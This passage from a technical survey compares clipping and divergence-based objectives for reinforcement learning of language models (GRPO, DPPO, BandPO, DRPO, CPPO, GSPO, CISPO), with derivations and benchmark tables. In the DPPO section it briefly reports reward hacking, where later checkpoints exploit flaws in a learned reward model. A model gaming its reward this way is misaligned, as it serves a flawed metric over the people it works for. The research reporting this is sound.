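| Uses the TV of the whole response, set to 0.05 | T | 4.1 |

The second row improves on the first because KL divergences add up exactly along a response. After t tokens, the total is at most 0.0001 · t, so by Pinsker's inequality, the bound on TV grows with the square root of t. The last two rows assume that most tokens change far less than the limit allows. If every token reached the limit, the KL divergence of the whole response would be 0.41 instead of 0.01. The last row also assumes that TV is at most 0.005 at any token.

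Li and colleagues describe their results as the first non-vacuous improvement guarantees for long responses, but with these numbers even the best bound is vacuous. It guarantees improvement only if the surrogate predicts a gain of more than 4.1, and the success rate can't rise by more than 1. Lowering the per-token KL limit to a millionth would reduce the 8.2 in the third row to 0.82, which is still a very demanding threshold for one update.

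All four bounds depend on the largest divergence in any state that a policy might reach, and clipping the sampled tokens doesn't control that. Li and colleagues propose leaving a response out of the update if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. They acknowledge that their guarantee still requires every reachable state to meet the limit, in which case the rule would never remove a response. They therefore recommend using the share of accepted responses to test whether the limit holds. Their experiments used a threshold of 0.05, 500 times the limit in the table.

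The error also depends on where in the response a change occurs. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that weights the TV at token t in proportion to T − t, the number of tokens still to come. In a response of 4,096 tokens, the first token has a weight of 4,095 and the last has a weight of zero. If the average TV over every opening stretch of the response also stays below a limit b, then b replaces one factor of TV_max in the penalty. With TV_max = 0.001 and b = 0.0002, the penalty falls from 34 to 6.7, though it still grows with the square of the response's length.

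These enormous penalties don't show that GRPO's updates are harmful, because the proofs again cover the worst case. A model can often phrase a step differently and still reach the right answer. GRPO raised the score of *DeepSeekMath*'s seven-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the easier GSM8K. A proof could avoid the problem of length by treating the whole response as one action, which makes the surrogate exact, but the ratio would then be the product of all the token ratios.

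### How often does clipping take effect?

In principle, clipping played no part in that success. *DeepSeekMath* reports a single update for each batch of responses, and at the first gradient step every ratio is 1, so there is nothing to clip. The small step size, with a learning rate of one millionth, kept the policy near the old one.

In practice, the ratio can differ from 1 even when GRPO takes only one step per batch. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) describes such a case, in which the program calculated the old and new probabilities separately at low precision. Rounding errors in the log-probability of an unlikely token could reach several units, and an error of three units gives a ratio of about 20. If such a token belongs to a wrong response, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the token's gradient is about 20 times as large as it should be.

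A few runs collapsed as a result, and in one, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82% to 40%. All the collapsed runs used a fine-tuning method whose shared weights change many parts of the network at once. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same objective was never affected. Adding a clip that stops the term for a wrong response from falling below 2 · A kept the gradients small.

Many training programs take several steps per batch to save time. Qi and colleagues took four steps on each batch of 512 responses in their stability tests, so clipping could take effect from the second step on. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that clipping in GRPO still doesn't put a hard limit on the update.

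Even with several steps, GRPO clips very few tokens. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced a method that clips whole responses, and this method clipped a share of tokens about a hundred times GRPO's. That share can't exceed 100%, so GRPO's must have been at most about 1%. The new method also learned more efficiently, so a low share of clipped tokens doesn't show that training is going well.

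*DCPO* (2025) attributes the low share to the model's confidence. After about 60 training steps, roughly 95% of the tokens that a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model generated had a probability above 0.9. The ratio of such a token can't exceed 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, so with ε = 0.2 it never reaches the upper limit of 1.2. To reach the lower limit, the token's probability would have to fall by at least 0.18. Clipping therefore affects mostly unlikely tokens. In a GRPO run that Qi and colleagues examined, the clipped tokens typically had a probability below 0.15 under the old policy.

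## Is a token's probability ratio a good measure of how far a language model has moved?

A ratio measures relative change, but TV, the distance in the improvement bounds, depends on how much probability moves. Suppose an update raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.0013. The ratio is 1.3, so with a positive advantage and a clip width of 0.2, PPO clips the token, although only 0.0003 of probability has moved. Suppose the same update also lowers a token with a negative advantage from 0.90 to 0.73. The ratio is 0.81, which is inside the clipping range, so the objective keeps pushing the token's probability down. But the other tokens in that state have gained a total of 0.17, so TV there is at least 0.17, more than 500 times the 0.0003 change that was clipped.

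If a token's old probability is p and its ratio is r, its probability has changed by p · |r − 1|. The change needed to reach a fixed clipping limit is therefore proportional to p. With ε = 0.2, a token at 0.001 reaches a limit after a change of 0.0002, while a token at 0.90 must fall by 0.18 to reach the lower limit and cannot reach the upper one, which would require a probability of 1.08.

The ratio is accurate on average, since half the mean of |r − 1| equals TV, but clipping tests one sample at a time. Suppose a rare token rises from 0.001 to 0.011 and all the others shrink slightly in proportion, so that TV is 0.01. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the sample is one of the other tokens and half of |r − 1| is 0.005, while in the remaining case it is 5.

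Such cases add up over a long response. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of the tokens generated by Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a 30-billion-parameter model.

### Rare tokens reach the upper limit first

This matters for exploration because when a model finds a good but unusual way to continue, training has to make some rare token common. Suppose every batch contains the token and each update raises its probability ratio exactly to the clipping limit. With an upper limit of 1.2, raising the token's probability from 0.001 to above 0.5 takes 35 updates. It would take four if each update could instead move 0.15 of probability to the token.

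Widening the clipping range for every token is a poor remedy. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with probability 0.08. An upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio lets that probability rise by only 0.016, and letting it rise by 0.4 would require a limit of about 6. But a token with probability 0.8 can't have a ratio above 1.25, so a limit of 6 would never constrain it.

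Qi and colleagues listed the tokens that GRPO clipped most often after 50 training steps on a four-billion-parameter model. Many were numbers and mathematical symbols, and others were words that organize an argument, such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus". The researchers conclude that clipping interferes with the tokens that matter most for reasoning. However, the lists rank tokens by raw count, so they also include "the" and the comma. Raw counts don't show that GRPO clips "Wait" more often than its frequency would predict.

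*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Clip-Higher, which raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and keeps the lower limit at 0.8. A token's probability can then climb from 0.001 to above 0.5 in 26 updates instead of 35, but the allowed change is still proportional to its current value.

According to *DAPO Reading Note* (2025), Yu and colleagues added their changes to GRPO one after another and measured accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. GRPO scored 30%. Leaving overlong responses out of the loss raised accuracy to 36%, and adding Clip-Higher then raised it to 38%. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain from Clip-Higher is less than one problem, and it might have been different if they had added the changes in another order.

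Later comparisons gave mixed results. Li and colleagues found that Clip-Higher's average score on three mathematics tests was 2 to 3 points higher than symmetric clipping's on three models and 0.7 points lower on a fourth. Wu and colleagues found that Clip-Higher raised the score from 24.8% to 31.4% on a model with eight billion parameters, but lowered it from 19.8% to 18.1% on one with 1.7 billion.

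### How the two limits affect entropy

Clip-Higher was designed to prevent entropy collapse. The entropy of a next-token distribution is −Σ p · ln p, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads more evenly across tokens. A choice between two tokens at 95% and 5% has an entropy of about 0.2, and one at 99.7% and 0.3% has about 0.02. When entropy collapses, a model gives nearly the same response every time. All the responses in a GRPO group then tend to get the same reward, which makes their advantages zero.

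*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the effects of the two limits. Its experiments first used random rewards to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Random rewards carry no information about which responses are good, so a steady trend in entropy has to come from the algorithm. Clipping at the upper limit lowered entropy, and clipping at the lower limit raised it. The same pattern appeared with real rewards on a model with three billion parameters. The plotted results are averages of three runs.

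This happens because rare tokens tend to reach both limits first. The upper limit holds entropy down by stopping these tokens from becoming common, while the lower limit holds it up by stopping them from disappearing. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the result, the upper limit has the stronger effect when the range is symmetric, so entropy falls even when the rewards are random.

More entropy doesn't always mean better learning. Qi and colleagues started from GRPO with Clip-Higher on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and removed one or both limits for tokens with an old probability below 0.1:

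- Without the upper limit, entropy stayed high, but the model learned hardly any faster.
- Without the lower limit, the model learned much faster at first, then got worse as entropy collapsed.
- Without either limit, learning was both fast and stable.

Only the treatment of rare tokens changed in this controlled test, so the result supports the complaint that clipping restrains them too much. Most of the extra speed came from letting the probabilities of rare tokens in bad responses fall further, which suggests that relaxing the upper limit, as Clip-Higher does, helps less than relaxing the lower one.

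### Testing the distribution instead of the ratio

Qi and colleagues' own method, Divergence PPO (DPPO), keeps the structure of PPO but measures the change in the state's next-token distribution. It removes a token's gradient only if both of these hold:

- The objective is pushing the ratio further from 1. Either A is positive and r is above 1, or A is negative and r is below 1.
- D > δ, where D is the TV or KL divergence between the old and new distributions for the next token.

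All other tokens contribute r · A, as in the plain surrogate. Replacing D with |r − 1| and δ with ε would give PPO's rule. DPPO therefore keeps the useful asymmetry that PPO gets from taking a minimum, and never blocks a gradient that brings a ratio back towards 1.

Comparing full distributions is difficult because it takes so much memory. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, a response of 16,384 tokens requires more than 1.6 billion probabilities from each policy. Qi and colleagues offer two versions that need less memory. The binary version distinguishes only the sampled token from all others, so its total variation is the size of the change in that token's probability. The top-K version also keeps the 20 most likely tokens separate and groups the rest together.

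Grouping tokens can hide a change but can't create one, so both versions give a lower bound on the true divergence. In the earlier example, where probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 became 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the binary TV is zero if the first token is sampled, so the binary version fails to detect the change, as PPO does. The top-K version would detect it, and in one training run the 20 most likely tokens held 99.4% of the probability on average at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps. However, the top-K version brought no significant gain over the binary version.

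The table shows how far a token's probability can move before each rule removes its gradient. The DPPO columns use the binary version with thresholds from the main experiments.

| Old probability | Clip-Higher (0.8 to 1.28) | DPPO, TV above 0.2 | DPPO, KL above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008 to 0.00128 | 0 to 0.201 | almost 0 to 0.054 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.128 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.03 to 0.22 |
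| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.64 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 to 1 | 0.70 to 1 | 0.78 to 0.97 |

Both DPPO rules give rare tokens far more room than clipping does, but only the KL rule is clearly stricter with common ones. A TV threshold of 0.2 never stops a falling token earlier than clipping does, so it would let the fall from 0.90 to 0.73 continue. It would also allow a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, a change of 0.19, which Qi and colleagues give as an example of a dangerous change that clipping misses. Any gain from the TV rule at this threshold must therefore come almost entirely from giving rare tokens more room.

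### What the DPPO experiments found

Qi and colleagues first tested whether a limit is needed when the learning rate is as low as one millionth. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should reach nearly 100% training accuracy. DPPO came close, while training without a mask collapsed.

They then looked for the smallest intervention that would prevent the collapse. Removing the gradient from tokens in below-average responses was enough if their probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. These tokens made up at most 0.5% of the updates. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent the collapse. A few very large decreases therefore seem to cause most of the problem. But a probability that falls by 0.5 has at least halved, so ordinary clipping would also have removed the gradient from every such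 token. The experiment shows that training needs some limit, but it gives no reason to prefer TV to the ratio.

The main comparison used about 13,000 mathematics problems and five set-ups, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters and the same training settings for each method. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with Clip-Higher and reached higher final scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in all five set-ups. The GRPO run collapsed in one of them. DPPO gave similar results for TV thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20, whereas GRPO was more sensitive to its upper clipping limit.

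DPPO also helped with a learned reward model. After 150 steps, a four-billion-parameter model trained with DPPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, compared with 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% before training. Later checkpoints earned more reward but scored lower on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the reward model, which small updates don't prevent.

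DPPO approximates the distance in its improvement bound but does not enforce the bound. With a total variation distance of 0.2 and the maximum response length of 16,384 tokens, the bound's quadratic penalty is about 21 million times the largest possible reward. Like clipping, DPPO's mask only removes gradients, so it can't keep the policy inside the limit.

### Deriving a clip interval from a divergence limit

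BandPO starts from the other end. Given a limit δ on the divergence in a state, which ratios could a token have without breaking it? For TV, the answer takes four steps:

1. Let the token's probability go from p to r · p. The other tokens must then share 1 − r · p.
2. The divergence is smallest when all the others change by the same factor, c = (1 − r · p)/(1 − p). Li and colleagues prove this for a whole family of divergences.
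3. In that case TV = ½ · [ p · |r − 1| + (1 − p) · |c − 1| ]. Since (1 − p)(c − 1) = p(1 − r), the two terms are equal and TV = p · |r − 1|.
4. Requiring TV ≤ δ gives 1 − δ/p ≤ r ≤ 1 + δ/p.

The interval must also stay between 0 and 1/p, the lowest and highest ratios a token can have. With δ = 0.1, a token with probability 0.08 may rise to 0.18, a ratio of 2.25, and a token with probability 0.8 may rise to 0.9, a ratio of 1.125. BandPO replaces 1 − ε and 1 + ε in the usual clipped objective with these limits.

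For the KL divergence from old to new, the same steps give

p · ln(1/r) + (1 − p) · ln(1/c) = δ

This equation usually has one solution below r = 1 and one above, and a program finds both numerically. Li and colleagues used this version with δ = 0.05.

These are DPPO's binary tests in another form. BandPO with a KL limit of 0.05 removes the gradient of exactly the tokens that DPPO's binary KL test removes at that threshold, so the last column of the earlier table applies to both. Different groups released the two papers a month apart, so BandPO's experiments are a useful second test of the rule.

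Under BandPO, too, a policy can break the divergence limit while a token's ratio stays inside the interval, because step 2 assumes the most favourable change in the other tokens. A ratio outside the interval does prove that the policy has broken the limit. The operator only stops rewarding movement beyond the interval and doesn't prevent it, although Li and colleagues write that it strictly confines the ratio. The trust-region theorem motivates the method, but they prove no bound on improvement and chose δ by experiment.

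They trained four models with each method, changing only the clipping rule, and repeated each experiment three times. The scores are average accuracy in per cent on AMC 2023 (an easier competition than AIME), AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

| Model | Symmetric clipping | Clip-Higher | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
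| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 |

The lead over Clip-Higher is modest, and some of it may come from tuning. Li and colleagues tried three values of δ on two of the models but kept the baselines' limits fixed. On the three-billion-parameter model, the other two values scored 20.4 and 20.3, slightly below Clip-Higher. On the seven-billion-parameter model, all three values beat Clip-Higher.

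In another variant, Li and colleagues loosened only the limits on common tokens, to match Clip-Higher. The average score fell on every model, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The effect is small, but it is the best evidence that clipping is too lenient with common tokens as well as too strict with rare ones.

The training records show that BandPO's extra entropy comes from clipping fewer low-probability tokens at the upper limit. On the three-billion-parameter model, BandPO and symmetric clipping clipped about the same number of tokens overall. But with symmetric clipping, tokens with probability below 0.2 that had hit the upper limit made up as much as 60% of all clipped tokens in the first 50 steps, as entropy collapsed. With BandPO they made up almost none, and entropy settled near 0.2 instead of 0.02.

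### Estimating the KL divergence from one token

Wu and colleagues' method, ATR-GRPO, also replaces the test on the ratio, but with an estimate of the KL divergence that needs only the sampled token:

r − 1 − ln r ≤ δ

The left-hand side, averaged over tokens sampled from the old policy, equals the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, because r averages 1 over those tokens. GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model uses the same formula with a different pair of policies.

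For a single token, however, the estimate depends only on r. Wu and colleagues prove that the test is equivalent to a fixed clipping range that extends further above 1 than below it. With their threshold of 0.07, the range is 0.671 to 1.422, whether the token's old probability is 0.001 or 0.9. The test therefore rejects a rise from 0.001 to 0.0015 but accepts a fall from 0.90 to 0.61. ATR-GRPO is effectively Clip-Higher with wider limits, and it leaves the mismatch between rare and common tokens unchanged.

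To test it, Wu and colleagues changed only the clipping rule, tuned the baselines and trained Qwen3-1.7B three times with each rule. The scores below are average accuracy on the same three competitions used to test BandPO, with the standard deviation over the runs.

| Clipping rule | Range for r | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, usual width | 0.8 to 1.2 | 19.8 ± 0.1 |
| Symmetric, best of five widths | not fixed in advance | 22.6 ± 0.6 |
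| ATR-GRPO | 0.671 to 1.422 | 23.4 ± 1.0 |
| Asymmetric | 0.671 to 1.5 | 19.7 ± 0.2 |
| Asymmetric | 0.671 to 1.6 | 21.9 ± 0.2 |
| Guided by the full KL divergence | depends on the token | 19.1 ± 0.7 |

The lead over the best symmetric range is within the spread of the runs. Raising the upper limit from 1.422 to 1.5 lowered the score by 3.7 points, and raising it further to 1.6 increased the score by 2.2 points. There is no obvious reason for the score to fall and then rise as the limit increases, so the differences probably contain more noise than is visible in three runs.

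Clipping guided by the full KL divergence (last row) scored lowest, although it is closer to what the theorem requires. This is evidence against the idea that a closer approximation to a trust region gives better training, though the same threshold of 0.07 may not suit the full divergence. The method's name refers to an approximate trust region, but in practice the improvement theorem only motivates the choice of formula.

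### A penalty on the change in probability

DPPO's mask stops pushing a token outwards but doesn't pull it back. Yao and colleagues add a pull in Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO), by adapting the quadratic penalty of Simple Policy Optimization (SPO). Each token contributes

r · A − |A| / (2δ) · p · (r − 1)²

The factor p, the token's old probability, is the only difference from SPO. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives p · (r − 1) = δ for a positive advantage and −δ for a negative one. The peak is therefore a fixed change in *probability*, the same boundary as in DPPO's binary TV test. The penalty multiplies the token's ordinary gradient by

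1 − |new probability − old probability| / δ

when the objective is pushing the ratio away from 1. The minus sign becomes a plus when the objective is pushing it back.

Suppose δ = 0.15 and a good token has risen from 0.3 to 0.6. Its gradient is multiplied by 1 − 0.3/0.15 = −1, so it keeps its full size but reverses direction. For a good token that has risen from 0.001 to 0.01, the factor is 0.94, so the rise can continue. SPO with ε = 0.2 would multiply that second token's gradient by −44, because its ratio is 10.

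Yao and colleagues compared five objectives in six settings, with models from 1.5 to 35 billion parameters and some runs at reduced numerical precision. DRPO matched or beat the best alternative in all six settings, and the ratio-based methods were often unstable, especially at low precision. Models trained with the plain surrogate did well in some settings but got worse during training in three. The accuracy of one fell from 25% to 17%.

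By the published formula, DRPO can't pull a token back from outside the trust region at the reported setting of δ = 12.5, although the paper credits its success to that pull. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the factor always lies between 0.92 and 1.08. The gradient therefore never reverses, and DRPO is almost the same as the plain surrogate. Lowering δ to 2.5 made little difference to the results, and the factor still can't fall below 0.6 at that setting. Unless the program scaled δ differently from the formula, something other than the pull must explain the gains.

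The comparison with DPPO is also less one-sided than the main results suggest. DPPO used a threshold of 0.15 throughout. When Yao and colleagues tuned it, 0.15 was still the best value on the 30-billion-parameter model at normal precision, and DRPO still performed better. At the lowest precision, DPPO matched DRPO with a threshold of 0.6. The paper has no improvement bound of its own and cites the earlier ones as motivation.

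### Different limits at different positions

All these rules treat the first and last tokens of a response the same way, although an early change affects everything the model writes afterwards. Mao and colleagues turned their position-weighted bound into a training rule, Cumulative Prefix-divergence Policy Optimization (CPPO). It keeps DPPO's top-K test but changes the threshold in two ways.

First, it multiplies the divergence at each token by a weight that falls steadily from 1 at the start of the longest allowed response to 0.8 at the end. With δ = 0.15, the limit on TV rises from 0.15 to about 0.19. Second, it keeps a budget for the text so far. If S is the sum of the weighted divergences of all earlier tokens and W is the sum of their weights, the weighted divergence of the current token may be at most

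the smaller of δ and δ + b · W − S

where b is the average divergence the budget allows per token. Take b = 0.015 and 100 earlier tokens with weights close to 1. If their average divergence is 0.010, the budget has no effect and the limit stays at 0.15. If the average is 0.016, the limit falls to 0.15 + 1.5 − 1.6 = 0.05. At 0.0165, it reaches zero, and CPPO removes the gradient of any token that is moving further from the old policy.

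If every token stayed within these limits, the penalty in the improvement bound would be about an eighth of the penalty under DPPO's uniform limit. But for responses of about 8,000 tokens, it would still exceed 350,000 times the largest reward. The bound guided the shape of CPPO's rule, but training doesn't enforce it. CPPO only removes gradients, which doesn't ensure that tokens stay within the limits. For models without earlier instruction training, Mao and colleagues also adjust b to each response's own divergences, although their theorem assumes b is fixed.

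The comparison with DPPO is the most tightly controlled one discussed here. Both methods used the same estimate of TV and the same δ. The scores are average accuracy on three years of AIME problems.

| Model | GRPO with Clip-Higher | DPPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9 | 28.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 8.9 | 10.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 24.0 | 28.9 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 38.2 | 49.2 | 54.8 |

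Each score is the best a method reached at any check during training, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic, and the comparison may favour methods whose scores fluctuate. The table also shows DPPO beating clipping again, but this isn't independent confirmation because Xiangxin Zhou co-wrote the DPPO, DRPO and CPPO papers.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether a token's position itself matters. On Qwen3-1.7B, they shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response, which kept the same set of limits but assigned them at random. The shuffled weights scored lower than the ordered ones. The position weights and the budget each improved on DPPO when used alone, and combining them worked best.

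## Should the ratio be taken per token or per response, and against which policy?

CPPO uses its weights and budget to try to account for how changes at different tokens combine. Multiplying the token ratios combines these changes exactly, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. The product of all the token ratios is the response ratio, written ρ.

### The response as a single action

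If we treat a whole response as one action, the problem has a single step. Let A be the reward minus the old policy's average reward on the same prompt. Then, with averages over prompts and over responses from the old policy,

J(π_new) − J(π_old) = the average of ρ · A ≥ the average of min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

As in any one-step problem, the clipped objective is a true lower bound on the return, whatever the clip width. It no longer needs the penalties that grew with the length of the response. The only remaining obstacle to a guarantee is sampling error, which is very large.

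If 1,000 tokens each have a ratio of 1.001, ρ is 2.7. If each has a ratio of 1.01, ρ is about 21,000. Real token ratios move in both directions, which keeps the average of ρ at 1 but doesn't keep its variance small. Suppose each token's ratio is equally likely to be 0.95 or 1.05. GRPO with ε = 0.2 would clip none of these tokens, but over 1,000 of them the average of ρ² is 1.0025¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 12. By a common rule of thumb, a batch of 512 weighted responses then gives an estimate only as precise as 512/12 ≈ 42 unweighted ones would. For 4,000 tokens, the average of ρ² is about 22,000, and the batch gives a less precise estimate than one unweighted response would.

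Clipping doesn't solve this. In the same example, only about 8% of the 1,000-token responses have a ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Good responses above that range and bad ones below it contribute no gradient, while a bad response with ρ = 100 has its gradient multiplied by 100.

### Token ratios as a first-order approximation

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, worked out what a token-level objective keeps of the exact one. They are members of the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. Write each token ratio as 1 + δₜ and multiply out:

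ρ = (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃)… = 1 + Σ δₜ + products of two or more δs

If every δ is small, the products of the δs are smaller still. Dropping them leaves 1 + Σ δₜ, which has the same gradient as the sum of the token ratios. The token-level surrogate is therefore a first-order approximation to the response-level objective. Its accuracy for 1,000 tokens with equal ratios is as follows.

| Ratio of each token | Exact ρ | First-order approximation |
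|---|---|---|
| 1.0001 | 1.105 | 1.1 |
| 1.001 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 1.01 | 21,000 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | −9 |

The last value is impossible for a ratio of probabilities. Qi and colleagues' error term Δ measures this bias. In return, the approximation has a much lower variance than ρ. When each token's ratio is 0.95 or 1.05, the variance of Σ δₜ is 2.5 for 1,000 tokens and 10 for 4,000, while the variance of ρ is about 11 and 22,000.

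The argument holds only for a plain sum over tokens, so it fails for GRPO, which divides by the length of each response. Liu and colleagues had reached the same conclusion from the policy gradient. When Zheng and colleagues added the division to their own algorithm, training stayed stable but the scores were lower.

### GSPO and the geometric mean

Five months earlier, the Qwen team's *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* had objected more strongly to token ratios. It describes GRPO's objective as ill-posed, because a weight on one sampled token can't correct a whole next-token distribution, and argues that the ratio should cover the same unit as the reward. The objection is too strong, because the noise in a single weight averages out over many responses, as it does with any importance weight. Chujie Zheng is the first author of both papers, and the later one goes back to token ratios and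 token clipping.

The method in the earlier paper, GSPO, replaces the response ratio with its geometric mean per token:

s = ρ^(1/|o|) = exp( the average of ln rₜ over the response )

where |o| is the number of tokens. Each response contributes min( s · A, clip(s) · A ), so GSPO either keeps or drops all its tokens together. The Qwen team clipped s at 0.9997 and 1.0004, whereas their tuned limits for GRPO were 0.8 and 1.27. The GSPO range looks extremely narrow, but what it allows for the whole response depends on the length.

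| Tokens in the response | Range of ρ that GSPO's limits allow |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 to 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 to 1.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 to 55 |

At 1,000 tokens, GSPO's range is similar to ordinary clipping of ρ with ε between 0.2 and 0.5. This also helps explain why GSPO clips about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO. If every token ratio is either 0.95 or 1.05, GRPO clips nothing, but s falls inside GSPO's range for only one 1,000-token response in eight.

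The Qwen team compared the two methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, splitting each batch into four minibatches. With the same compute and the same number of prompts, GSPO reached higher reward in training and scored higher on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks. The team then used it to train the Qwen3 models.

The comparison used a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only a few of its many sub-networks (experts) for each token. After a single gradient step, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same text had changed, and the token ratios fluctuated drastically. GRPO converged only with Routing Replay, which reuses the old policy's choice of experts when computing the new probabilities. GSPO didn't need it, because most of the fluctuation averages out over a long response.

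Multiplying the gradient by the weight s probably contributes little, since a factor of 0.9997 or 1.0004 hardly changes it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on another model of the same design, in which training curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped. Any benefit therefore probably comes mainly from the decision to keep or drop a response.

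### Why GSPO loses the lower bound

Taking the geometric mean loses the exact bound that made the response ratio attractive. Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt, and an update changes their probabilities slightly.

| Response | Tokens | Old probability | New probability | ρ | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 10 | 0.250 | 0.251 | 1.004 | 1.0004 |
| Correct, long | 100 | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.992 | 0.9999 |
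| Wrong, long | 100 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 1.002 | 1.00002 |

The success rate falls from 50% to 49.9%. With advantages of +0.5 for correct responses and −0.5 for the wrong one, the average of ρ · A is −0.001, which equals the drop in success rate. But the average of s · A is +0.000035, so GSPO's objective rises, even though every s is within the clipping range. For a small change, s − 1 is about (ρ − 1)/|o|, so GSPO has a form of GRPO's length bias, in which the short response counts ten times as much per unit of probability as the long ones.

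If all responses had the same length, GSPO's gradient would point in the right direction at the start of an update, but its objective still would not be a lower bound. When a wrong response of 1,000 tokens becomes 7.4 times as likely, ρ − 1 is 6.4, while s − 1 is 0.002. Even after multiplying s − 1 by the length to put both on the same scale, the loss in GSPO's objective is only 2, compared with 6.4.

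*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects on more practical grounds that using one ratio for all tokens makes it harder to credit each token separately, and that narrow clipping limits may hold back learning. The first objection applies nearly as much to GRPO, because GRPO already gives every token in a response the same advantage.

### CISPO clips the weight and keeps the gradient

By contrast, the Chinese company MiniMax stopped dropping tokens altogether. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on its reasoning model, traces GRPO's poor results in early experiments to the loss of rare words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha". Clipping dropped these words after the first update on a batch, and MiniMax made 16 updates per batch. Raising the upper limit, as in *DAPO*, helped less in this set-up.

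MiniMax's method, CISPO, gives each token the gradient

min( r, 1 + ε_high ) · A · ∇ ln π_new

where ε_high sets the upper limit. The program treats the first factor as a fixed number and doesn't differentiate it. A good token that has passed the limit therefore keeps pushing its own probability up, with a constant weight, until training on the batch ends. A bad token whose ratio has risen to 10 gets a weight of 1 + ε_high instead of the 10 it would get in PPO. CISPO thus limits how much one token can dominate the gradient, but not how far the policy moves.

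A four-token response with ratios of 1.5, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7 illustrates the differences. The product of the ratios is 0.945 and their geometric mean is 0.986. The table shows the factor that multiplies A · ∇ ln π_new for each token, omitting constants that depend on the response's length.

| Method | Response is good (A > 0) | Response is bad (A < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact response ratio, ε = 0.2 | 0.945 for every token | 0.945 for every token |
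| GRPO, ε = 0.2 | 0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 | 1.5, 1.0, 0.9, 0 |
| GSPO, 0.9997 to 1.0004 | 0.986 for every token | 0 for every token |
| CISPO, upper limit 1.2 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 |

If the response is good, GSPO keeps raising the first token's probability, even though it is already 50% higher, because the falls in the other two offset it in the response's ratio. If the response is bad, GSPO discards all four tokens, including the first, whose probability should be brought back down.

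In MiniMax's comparison on a 32-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, CISPO beat GRPO and DAPO at the same number of steps, and it matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half the steps. Qi and colleagues object that CISPO ignores the trust region, because it keeps applying gradients when the divergence is already large. There is some evidence for this concern, as training collapsed when Zheng and colleagues took several steps per batch without clipping. Those runs still capped the weights at 5, so they resembled CISPO with a loose limit. But their model was a mixture of experts running at low precision, which is a harder test than MiniMax's.

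### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

So far, the old policy has both generated the samples and set the centre of the clipping range. In large-scale training, these are often different policies, even when nobody intends it. Inference software generates responses as fast as possible, and separate training software computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so they assign different probabilities to the same token.

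Let π_sample be the policy as the inference software runs it, and π_old the same weights in the training software. The full ratio then has two factors:

π_new / π_sample = ( π_old / π_sample ) × ( π_new / π_old )

The first factor is the mismatch ratio, written k, and the second is the usual ratio r. The surrogate needs the product of the two, because the correction for old data works only if the denominator is the probability with which the token was actually sampled. Implementations usually recompute the old probabilities with the training software, which makes every r equal to 1 at the first step and leaves k out of the surrogate.

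Training can fail without it. At MiniMax, the correlation between the two programs' token probabilities was a little above 0.9, and the reward did not grow. The engineers traced the mismatch to the network's output layer. Computing that layer at 32-bit precision raised the correlation to about 0.99, and training then succeeded.

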